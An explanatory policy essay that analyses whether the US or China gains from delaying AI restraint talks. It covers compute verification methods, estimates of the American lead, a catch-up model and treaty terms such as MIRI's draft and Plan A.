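# Which side gains from delaying AI restraint talks when verification is available

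## The dispute over who gains from waiting

Whether rival states can agree to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on when they negotiate, because the gap between them changes while they talk. The United States and China, the two strongest powers in the field, argued over this in public in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable models. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would allow more time for safety work while the United States kept its lead (Amodei, 2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he also warned that Chinese projects could pass American companies if those companies slowed down by more than their lead, and that he asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China in the meantime.

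Chinese state media saw the essay as a plan to keep the United States ahead. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that editorial writers at the state-backed newspaper called it a "Cold War playbook". *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, also in The Straits Times, reports that China Daily accused American executives of a coordinated effort to preserve American dominance. Whatever the motives, stopping today would keep the leading side ahead, while in two years the gap may have closed or doubled. It is therefore unclear which side gains from each month without an agreement, and whether the answer changes once inspectors have the tools to check one.

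The *leader* is the state ahead in advanced AI, and the *laggard* is the state behind it that could still catch up. *Restraint talks* are negotiations between states on limiting AI development, for example by capping or pausing it. Most of Amodei's plan falls outside this definition, since two of its three steps concern companies and democratic governments, and only the last involves a deal with a rival state. A *freeze in place* holds each side at its present level, which preserves the gap between them. A *common ceiling* sets the same limit for both sides, whatever their present levels.

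*Stalling* means prolonging or refusing talks because a side expects better terms later. A government that would reject any limit at any date is not stalling, and neither is one that would sign tomorrow if it could check the other side's conduct. All three look much the same to the other side.

*Ready verification* means methods for checking compliance that both sides have built, tested and accepted before they sign a deal. Readiness matters because the talks may start in a hurry. The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes a president who has to settle a national strategy on AI during a short emergency. In that scenario, governments don't have several years to set up a technical bureaucracy, so they go ahead with whatever they have.

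### What inspectors would check

Inspectors cannot directly observe how advanced a country's AI is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a direct ban on dangerous AI as infeasible for now, because people understand the dangers too poorly, and instead proposes making sure that nobody uses AI chips for large training runs. A training run is the long computation that produces a new model, and the biggest ones use many thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would therefore focus on the chips, the data centres that house them, and what the chips are doing.

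The first step in verification is to find the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several methods, including checking documents from the companies that equip data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. Satellite and infrared images could point inspectors to suspicious sites. Inspectors could also check data centres for hidden rooms full of undeclared chips, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies the design of nuclear facilities.

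Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to establish how the owners use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* first excludes hardware too weak for a large training run, such as personal computers, which spares most owners from inspection and keeps the cost down. The remaining chips need closer inspection because they can both train new models and run old ones. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let existing services such as ChatGPT continue, so its inspectors would have to tell permitted use from prohibited training. One method is to cap the speed at which chips exchange data, since training a large model across many chips requires heavy traffic between them. Inspectors can also look for clues from outside the building by measuring power draw, heat and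 network traffic. The treaty also provides for chips that an international council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance.

Verification might look like Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses as a test case. Each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Companies disclose their research and train models only in audited clusters.

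Sceptics doubt that limits on AI can be verified as well as limits on arms were. A columnist in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the Cold War SALT talks capped missiles, which a satellite can count, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, adds that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. These objections are much stronger against some limits than others. A rule about how fast AI may improve itself would be very hard to check, because it concerns ideas and software. A rule about large clusters of chips would be easier to check, because the chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and the inspectors in these proposals would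 go inside. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that checks focused on AI chips would miss strong models if developers learned to train them over thousands of scattered consumer devices.

A state would refuse to sign without such checks because, if it stopped while its rival secretly continued, it would give up its position for nothing. In Gan's model, both countries gain from a joint pause, but each is still tempted to cheat. Inspectors also have to catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond, so a method that finds a secret project two years late is close to useless. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks a deal with China needs either strong verification or terms so modest that a violation would bring no existential military advantage.

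The definition above includes the word "accepted" because verification carries risks. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see where the data centres are vulnerable or how a company trains its models. Tools that work in a laboratory are not ready in the sense used here if one government will not admit them to its territory.

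### Four predictions about ready verification

Suppose the tools exist and both governments accept them. People who think about such deals expect quite different things to follow.

The hopeful prediction is that verification will shorten stalling. Governments can respectably put off a deal because compliance cannot be checked, and some use this to hide less respectable reasons. Once inspectors can check, a government that still wants to wait has to give another reason, and a government that sincerely feared cheating no longer faces that obstacle. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for the United States to speed up verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements.

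How much verification helps depends on what kept the two sides from pausing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, each choosing between racing and pausing, and sorts the results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both find it rational to pause. In Trust, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will exploit it. Good inspection directly addresses that fear. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race, even if both governments admit that racing will probably end in ruin. Confirming the rival's compliance would not be enough to sustain a pause there; the two sides would also need a penalty for breaking it that outweighs the prize for winning. In the remaining world, which the New Indian Express columnist identifies as Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing to close the gap.

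A second view is that ready verification helps the leader by bringing a freeze forward. If the two sides first had to develop the tools, that might take two years, which the laggard would spend catching up. With the tools ready, they could freeze next month, with most of the gap intact. If this is right, a laggard has reason to be suspicious of a rival who offers a complete set of inspection tools. But this reasoning depends on the gap shrinking, an assumption people often leave unstated. If the leader is pulling away, an early freeze keeps the laggard from falling further behind, so the laggard should be the one asking for it. Even when the tools are ready, an early freeze still requires the laggard's agreement.

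Others expect a *rush*, meaning extra building or training before a limit takes effect, so that the additions are counted or kept under it. While a treaty looks unlikely, nobody has much reason to hurry because of it. Ready verification makes a binding limit credible, perhaps with a date attached, and a chip installed the week before that date may then be worth far more than one installed the week after. The laggard has the more obvious motive under a freeze in place, because the freeze would lock in whatever gap remains on that day. A leader could also rush to widen its margin. A rush differs from the Subversion world, where the laggard continues after the leader has stopped, because in a rush both sides may fully intend to comply from the agreed date.

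These three predictions can all come true in the same case. Shorter talks might lead to an earlier freeze, and the prospect of it might set off the rush.

In all three, the side that delays tends to be the laggard. A fourth possibility is that the leader delays. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one and argues that, as AI improves, such an advantage increasingly becomes one in speed and manpower, because more chips can run more AI researchers. Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down. The same argument also gives a leader a reason to put off signing, because it will have more to bargain with next year. Fist and colleagues recommend extending the American lead, partly for leverage in international negotiations, and their list of recommendations also includes verification technology.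 These goals are compatible, since a leader can build the inspection tools now and use them later, when the terms are better.

The leading side may also decline to talk about limits because it thinks it can win outright. When President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown on 14 September, The Straits Times quoted him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This attitude differs from waiting for better terms, and ready verification would do little to change it.

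### Why a deal that helps both sides can still fail

Two sides may fail to sign a deal even if both would gain from it and each can verify that the other complies. A small example with invented numbers shows why. The numbers stand for everything a government cares about, including security, money and the risk of a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Worth to the leader | Worth to the laggard |
|---|---:|---:|
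| No deal, the race continues | 50 | 30 |
| Freeze in place, signed now | 70 | 40 |
| Common ceiling, signed now | 55 | 55 |
| Freeze in place, signed in a year, if the gap has narrowed | 60 | 50 |

Signing either a freeze or a ceiling now would leave both the leader and the laggard better off than racing. The leader still holds out for the freeze, which is worth 15 more to it than the ceiling, and the laggard holds out for the ceiling because it values that deal more. The race continues while they disagree.

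If the laggard expects the gap to narrow over the coming year, it can expect a freeze to be worth 50 by then instead of 40. Waiting is worthwhile if the laggard expects to lose less than 10 from another year of racing, including the risk that something goes badly wrong or that no deal is on offer afterward. The leader loses 10 from the same delay, on top of its own losses from racing, so it should be willing to improve its offer today. It might propose terms worth 60 to itself and 50 to the laggard right away, which would save both of them the year. This could fail if the governments disagree about how fast the gap is closing, because terms that seem absurdly generous to the leader could still seem inadequate to the laggard. It could also fail if the laggard doubts that the leader will keep to a generous bargain once the leader's position improves.

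Gan cites the economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas, who showed that conflict can break out even when no party misjudges the facts, because an advantage won today continues to bring benefits later.

Inspectors can tell each government whether the other is complying, which makes every deal in the table more dependable. But the two governments still have to agree on which deal to choose, and one of them may still expect a better deal next year. Ready verification could therefore shorten the delay in one case and have no effect in another, so each case has to be examined separately.

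### How to judge a case

The order below matters, because each step uses the results of the ones before it.

1. Measure the lead. Find out how far behind the laggard is today, and separately how long it would need to draw level if the leader stopped. The two figures can differ a great deal, since a laggard that learns by copying has less to copy once the leader stands still.
2. Look at the terms on the table. A freeze in place, a common ceiling and the date on which inspectors count each side's chips can all shift the advantage from one side to the other.
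3. For each side, compare signing now with signing later. Include the expected change in the gap, the danger and expense of racing in the meantime, and the chance that the later deal never comes.
4. Repeat the comparison with ready verification. See whether fear of cheating was the real obstacle, or whether the side that is waiting would find it worthwhile to wait anyway.
5. Check for a rush. Ask how long the period between announcement and enforcement will be, how much either side could build in it, and whether the terms would let it keep what it built.
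6. Compare the result with earlier arms negotiations, in which leaders and laggards faced similar choices and the outcome is on record.
7. Put in the current facts and date the verdict. If the gap starts to widen where it had been closing, the side that gains from delay can change within months.

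## Measuring the lead and the time needed to catch up

How far the United States is ahead of China depends on what you measure. If a deal limits training runs, the gap in model capability matters most. If it limits chips, negotiators will look at how many each side owns and how many more it can make. Adoption, meaning how widely people and companies use the models, also matters because it affects what each country would lose by freezing development.

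### Models, computing power, chips and adoption

The best data on the lead compare AI models. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of that index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses Epoch AI's seven-month figure, assumes that the gap will persist, and adds that a state's incentives on entering an agreement may depend sensitively on it.

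The American lead is much larger in installed computing power. Parrack's ratio of about nine to one doesn't translate directly into months, since a country with fewer chips can still produce a strong model by putting a large part of them into one training run. The shortage limits the country more when it wants to run many copies of that model or test many research ideas at once.

Chip production also favours the United States and its suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (November 2026) compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, which performs 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) at low precision, with Nvidia's Rubin R200, which reaches 50 petaflops when running models. By these figures, China would need about 25 of the Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and it would have to make them in quantity. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US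 curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training.

The American lead is less clear in adoption, which is hard to measure with a single ratio. According to Caixin Global's (2026) April summary of Stanford's AI Index, the United States leads in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and in the number of leading models, by 50 to 30, while China leads in research publications and robots. Chinese models also tend to be cheap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable small American model on five of seven benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the American coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese one. Wide use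 does not necessarily bring in much money, though. CAISI (2026) puts the 2025 revenue of Z.ai, one of China's leading developers, at only $105 million.

The American lead over China is different from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, though people often confuse the two. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average. That figure doesn't measure the American lead, because although China's strongest models are mostly open-weight, Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model. Tom's Hardware makes a related mistake when it warns that Chinese models may fall nine months behind, since it adds a guess about the effect of new restrictions to an estimate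 of the open-weight lag.

Estimates of how far individual Chinese models lag vary a good deal. The Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, when it was the strongest Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) measured the model's lag on two indices.

| Date | Comparison | Months behind | Estimate by |
|---|---|---:|---|
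| 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese models against best US models, average | 7 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 against leading US models | about 8 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware |

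The low figure comes from an index that gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese developers do well at. In scaling01's view, that index measures everyday usefulness, while Epoch AI's index comes closer to measuring general ability because it accounts for each test's difficulty.

The gap also differs by subject. In July the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached an average of step 17 in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks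 would therefore see a much larger lead than one worried about office work.

All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to some version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 also suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest systems when Kimi K3 came out.

A fair estimate of the American lead in general capability in late 2026 is six to eight months. This estimate is based on public models and could be off by a few months either way.

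### How long the laggard would need

Every figure in that table is a *raw lead*, the number of months since the leader was where the laggard is now. A leader considering a pause also needs to know the *catch-up time*, the number of months the laggard would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. In Li Gan's model, the catch-up time can be much longer than the raw lead.

Gan has the laggard advance in two ways. Call the gap in capability *G*. Each month the laggard gains a fixed amount *a* from its own research. It also closes a share *δ* of the gap through *diffusion*, meaning whatever it copies or learns from the leader:

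laggard's progress per month = a + δG

This is the simple version. In the full model, the laggard's own research speeds up as it gains computing power and as its AI systems help with the work.

While the leader keeps moving, it reopens the gap as fast as a laggard that is keeping pace can close it. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks by the whole of the laggard's progress:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap is G₀ on the day the leader stops, then after *t* months it is

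G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero and solving for *t* gives the catch-up time *T*:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The quantity *u* is the ratio of the laggard's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Copying then supplies a fraction *u*/(1 + *u*) of the laggard's progress, or half if *u* is 1.

The raw lead comes from the same quantities. A laggard that was keeping pace moved at a + δG₀, and so did the leader. The leader therefore covered the present gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this raw lead leaves a formula that contains only *u*:

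T / raw lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

This is Gan's first proposition. For a laggard that does all its own research, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. The more the laggard depends on copying, the longer the leader can pause before the laggard catches up.

Suppose the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months. The ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Copying supplies 3.9/4.9 of the laggard's progress, or about 80%. The catch-up formula gives δ = ln(4.9)/12, so the laggard closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month by copying. If the starting gap is 100 points, the laggard's own research adds another 3.4 points a month.

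| Months after the leader stops | Gap left (points) | Laggard's speed (points a month) | Share of progress from copying |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 70% |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 55% |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0% |

The laggard closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. At the start it can learn a lot from published methods, the answers of stronger models, and the knowledge that a certain approach succeeded. As it catches up, less remains to copy, and the stopped leader adds nothing new. By the last month the laggard has to work out almost everything for itself and moves at a fifth of its original speed.

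The laggard would reach the leader's present level sooner if the leader kept advancing than if it stopped, because it would keep getting new things to copy. At 16.7 points a month, it would cover the 100 points in six months, though it would still be six months behind the leader. A forecast of ordinary progress therefore can't be used to determine how long the laggard would take to catch up with a leader that had stopped. For example, scaling01 estimates from past trends that Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its release, but that forecast assumes the Americans keep releasing models in the meantime.

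### How far to trust the twelve months

The inputs to this example are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which judged that the raw lead might be four to eight months and the catch-up time roughly 12 months. Gan states that they are not estimates of any country's capabilities. No leading country has ever stopped developing AI, so nobody has been able to observe how long a rival would then take to catch up.

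The 80% estimate is therefore only as reliable as the 12-month figure behind it, and small changes in the raw lead change it substantially. With the same catch-up time, a four-month raw lead implies that copying supplies 94% of the laggard's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. Gan's full model, which includes accelerating research, gives 81% for a six-month lead.

Computing power offers a rough check on the assumption. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed. In Gan's full model, the laggard's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed, which corresponds to less than 2% of the leader's computing power. Parrack's ratio would give China about 11%, which should allow about a third of the leader's speed. Gan also runs the model with stronger laggards, keeping the six-month raw lead. A laggard whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed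 catches up in 9.1 months, and one at 42% catches up in 7.6 months.

On these figures, a six-month American lead would last eight or nine months after a halt. The calculation is rough because Parrack's ratio covers all AI computing power, and the two countries may devote different shares of it to research. But an American official who relied on a full year would be optimistic about how little China can do alone.

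Catch-up time also changes while neither side advances its AI, because both keep installing chips they could later use to cheat. This change matters more for inspections than for the current size of the lead.

### Whether the gap is closing or growing

A side deciding whether to wait needs to know if the gap is widening or narrowing. The published measures conflict on this, even when they cover the same months.

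Chinese models came closer to American ones on several tests in 2026. On LiveBench, a set of regularly updated questions, the difference between the best American and Chinese scores fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% in the autumn, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. In May, however, CAISI found that the gap was widening, though The Decoder pointed out that it was holding steady on the Artificial Analysis index. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November Anthropic's best model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model 47, partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its methods.

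Some of this disagreement comes from timing. Chinese developers tend to release a major model every several months, so their lag looks smallest just after a release. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because American companies had released better models. A percentage difference on a single test can also shrink because the leading models have few questions left to get right.

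It is more useful to look at what drives the gap. If the leader moves at speed *v*, then in Gan's model the gap changes each month by

v − a − δG

The lead grows if the leader speeds up, if the laggard's own research slows, or if copying gets harder. How much each factor matters depends on how the laggard makes progress. The table below shows what a six-month lead becomes after one year, calculated from Gan's equation with the leader's speed held constant.

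| Change | Laggard gets 80% of its progress from copying | Laggard does all its own research |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copying becomes half as effective | 9.3 months | 6 months |
| Laggard's own research runs at half speed | 6.6 months | 12 months |

If China mostly copies American models, protecting those models would widen the lead quickly, and taking away Chinese chips would do much less. If China mostly does its own research, the reverse is true.

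American agencies and companies believe that copying matters a great deal, especially *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* also judges that distillation is not the major factor.

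Distillation is only part of diffusion. Even without it, Chinese developers could read published research and see from each American release which approaches worked.

By November the American companies' defences were having some effect. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Etnet's *智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Reuters report, says the same safeguards slowed Moonshot, which then turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models. So the copying rate has probably fallen, but by less than it would have if every American developer had equally good defences.

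China's own research depends heavily on chips. Since 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, these companies could use Nvidia's chips without importing them. Moonshot relies on these data centres. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses access to them entirely, and that computing power inside China could not make up the difference. In that case, Moonshot's Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.

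A complete loss is the worst case. VOA reports that some existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission and that officials will review requests one by one. Other Chinese developers are less exposed. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its chips, and Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the rule's effect on the gap may be temporary.

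Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation soon affect intermediate releases, because developers use other models' answers in the later stages of training. Limits on computing power take longer to have their full effect, because they affect the large initial training runs behind each new flagship model.

The leader's speed is the hardest of the three to predict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their own models already speed up their research, according to The Decoder. If this help became self-sustaining, each better model would produce the next one faster, and the side with more computing power could pull away. The public record up to September 2026 shows no such acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. It puts the rate at 6 points a year for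 non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through a problem at length. The steady rise is evidence against self-sustaining research having already pushed the leader ahead. AI may still be doing much of the research, since the problems may be getting harder at the same time, and progress could speed up later.

If progress speeds up, the gap between what the two sides' models can do will grow even if the lead stays the same in months. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and covers the second half of that distance in about three months. By Gan's equations, a rival following the same path six months behind would be only 29% of the way there when the leader finished.

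On balance, the evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap narrowed until the summer on most public tests, with CAISI's results as the main exception, and has probably begun to widen since. The evidence for widening is limited to a few product releases, a new rule and anonymous accounts of delays. It would be much stronger if the next Chinese flagship models arrived late and scored well below the American models available at the time.

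### Why beliefs about direction matter

If an agreement would freeze both sides where they are, the laggard gains by waiting when the gap is shrinking, and the leader gains by waiting when it is growing. But each government has to rely on its own forecast of the gap, and the two forecasts may differ. The table does not account for the downsides of racing for another year.

| | Leader expects the gap to shrink | Leader expects the gap to grow |
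|---|---|---|
| **Laggard expects the gap to shrink** | Leader wants to sign, laggard waits | Both wait |
| **Laggard expects the gap to grow** | Both want to sign | Leader waits, laggard wants to sign |

This table does not show how the gap actually changes. Suppose the raw lead is six months. The leader expects it to grow to nine months over the next year, and the laggard expects it to shrink to three, so both put off signing. If the lead instead stays at six months, they face the same freeze on the same terms a year later, and neither has gained anything from another year of racing.

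Something like this could easily have happened in 2026, because the public evidence changed so quickly. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort, before the release of Kimi K3, in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. An official in Beijing who believed that article had a reason to wait, but seven weeks later the reports of delayed models gave the same official a reason to hurry, even though many of the causes of those delays already existed in October. A state newspaper's headline doesn't prove what China's leaders think, and they may have known about the delays well before the press did.

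A leader who believes the gap is closing may also respond by speeding up instead of signing. After Kimi K3's release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States could not risk slowing its developers with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The table implies that a shrinking lead makes an early freeze more attractive to the leader, but Sacks took it as a reason to go faster, which makes sense if he thought the United States could still pull away.

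## Which terms favour the leader and which the laggard

Some caps on AI would freeze the American lead, but others would let the laggard catch up, and a strict one could erase much of the lead as soon as it took effect. People on both sides tend to assume that any cap would freeze the lead, as did both Amodei and the Chinese editorial writers who attacked his essay.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the laggard has 40, and each can add 20 units a year if nothing stops it. The table shows where they would stand after four years.

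| Terms | Leader | Laggard | Leader's advantage | Gap in units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No limit | 180 | 120 | 1.5 to 1 | 60 |
| Freeze in place | 100 | 40 | 2.5 to 1 | 60 |
| Common ceiling at 120 | 120 | 120 | none | 0 |
| Common ceiling at 30 | 30 | 30 | none | 0 |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 2 | 180 | 72 | 2.5 to 1 | 108 |

A freeze in place keeps the leader's advantage at 2.5 to 1, when the laggard would otherwise have cut it to 1.5 to 1. A fixed ratio also favours the leader here, although it sounds fairer because both sides can grow. It holds the laggard to eight new units a year when it could build 20, and the gap in units grows by 80%.

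Under a common ceiling of 120 units, the leader can grow by a fifth and the laggard can triple. The leader reaches the ceiling in one year, and the laggard catches up three years later. A common ceiling of 30 would require the leader to give up 70 units and the laggard only ten, so a leader would accept it only if it feared the race more than it valued its lead.

These results change if the leader builds faster. Suppose it adds 60 units a year and the laggard adds ten. With no limit, the leader would have 340 units after four years and the laggard 80, a ratio of more than four to one. Either a freeze in place or a fixed ratio would now protect the laggard's relative position. Under the fixed ratio, the leader could have only 200 units when the laggard had 80. In general, a fixed ratio restrains whichever side would otherwise grow faster in percentage terms.

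A generous ceiling is also of little use to a laggard that cannot get chips. If export controls kept the laggard at 40 units, a common ceiling of 120 would let the leader build a three-to-one advantage, which is larger than the one it has today.

If a ceiling is below present levels, the treaty has to deal with the surplus. A leader that only switches off its extra 70 units could return to 100 on the day the agreement collapsed, while the laggard could return only to 40. Destroying the surplus chips would make the equality last longer, though the leader might still have better factories.

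Many proposals limit the size of a training run but let countries own more chips than one run may use. With a limit of 30 units per run, a leader with 100 could carry out three runs at once. The two sides might then have equally good models, but the leader could run 2.5 times as many copies.

### Why the gap can change while the chips stand still

Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. Finke concludes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if the cap were below the amount developers commonly use.

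A rough way to combine the two factors is to multiply them:

effective computing power = chips × efficiency of the algorithms

Suppose the leader's algorithms are seven months ahead and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The leader's algorithms are then 3^(7/12), or about 1.9, times as efficient as the laggard's. With 2.5 times the chips as well, the leader has an effective advantage of about 4.7 to 1, which equals 17 months of algorithmic progress.

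If chips stay frozen at 100 for the leader and 40 for the laggard, but the laggard learns all of the leader's methods from published papers or from researchers who change jobs, the leader's advantage falls to 2.5 to 1. That is a lead of ten months, seven months shorter than before.

The gap can also grow under the same freeze if both sides keep their discoveries secret. In Gan's model, quadrupling the chips doubles research speed, so a laggard with 40% of the leader's chips would do research at 63% of the leader's speed. Over a year, the leader's algorithms would become three times as efficient and the laggard's twice as efficient, raising the leader's effective advantage from 4.7 to 7.1. A laggard facing a freeze on chips should therefore care a great deal about whether the leader's researchers may still publish.

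A single discovery could make either forecast wrong. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. If the two sides had equal algorithms and only the laggard found a similar improvement, its 40 units of computing power would do the work of 288, and the leader would be behind until it learned the same method.

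### What the MIRI draft gives each side

MIRI's draft treaty restricts algorithms as well as chips. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Chinese developers have already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Like the common ceiling at 30, this limit would require both countries to reduce their largest training runs, and the country with the larger runs would have to reduce them more.

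However, existing models could stay in service, and companies could train them further with up to 10²³ operations. This would come close to freezing existing AI in place, so the country with the best models on the day the treaty took effect would keep the best models.

How long that lead would last depends on the research ban. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, new models trained within the limit would take about four years to match an older model trained with 100 times the permitted compute. The draft restricts research that would make training much more efficient, so the older model would stay ahead for longer if the ban worked. MIRI's researchers list among the drawbacks that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It would cede the lead in future training, but the United States would keep more of its present lead than that phrase suggests.

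The United States would also keep its larger stock of chips, in data centres that inspectors monitor. China would gain the right to buy more, because MIRI's draft treaty presumes approval for sales of AI chips between member states. Both governments would have to consent to sales of chipmaking equipment. MIRI reasons that chips become obsolete within a few years, whereas a factory can keep making them long after a country has left the treaty.

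This arrangement would give China chips while leaving it dependent on foreign suppliers. The draft also restricts research into better chip fabrication, which might stop Chinese companies from developing the missing equipment themselves. It is unclear whether the restriction covers techniques that other countries have already mastered, and a Chinese negotiator would want that clarified before signing.

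China's largest gain would be political. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's Executive Council, which takes decisions by consensus. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve in writing any training run between the two thresholds before it began. China, though behind, would gain a veto over American training runs, which it could never get by racing. The United States would get the same power over Chinese runs, but it starts with less to fear from them.

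The vetoes also matter when someone wants to relax the limits. If American researchers decided that larger models had become safe, China could still refuse to raise the threshold. A government could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Either government would be unlikely to obey that rule if it were leaving because it felt threatened. Finke, who doesn't assume that signatories can shut down one another's chips, recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly a rival could build a large data centre.

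### Plan A and the speed of a moving ceiling

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself, describes the terms in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

Besides auditing each other's data centres, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together at the same rate. Existing companies keep training models, which become available to everyone in the world. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop raising the ceiling when AI roughly matches the most brilliant humans, and they use those systems to work on safety.

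Alexander writes that China consents partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". It also shares American worries about the speed of AI. The United States gives up its lead in capability. In return, it can slow down without China overtaking it, and its auditors can see inside Chinese data centres. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much danger American leaders see in the race. Plan A assumes that several new models have already frightened them.

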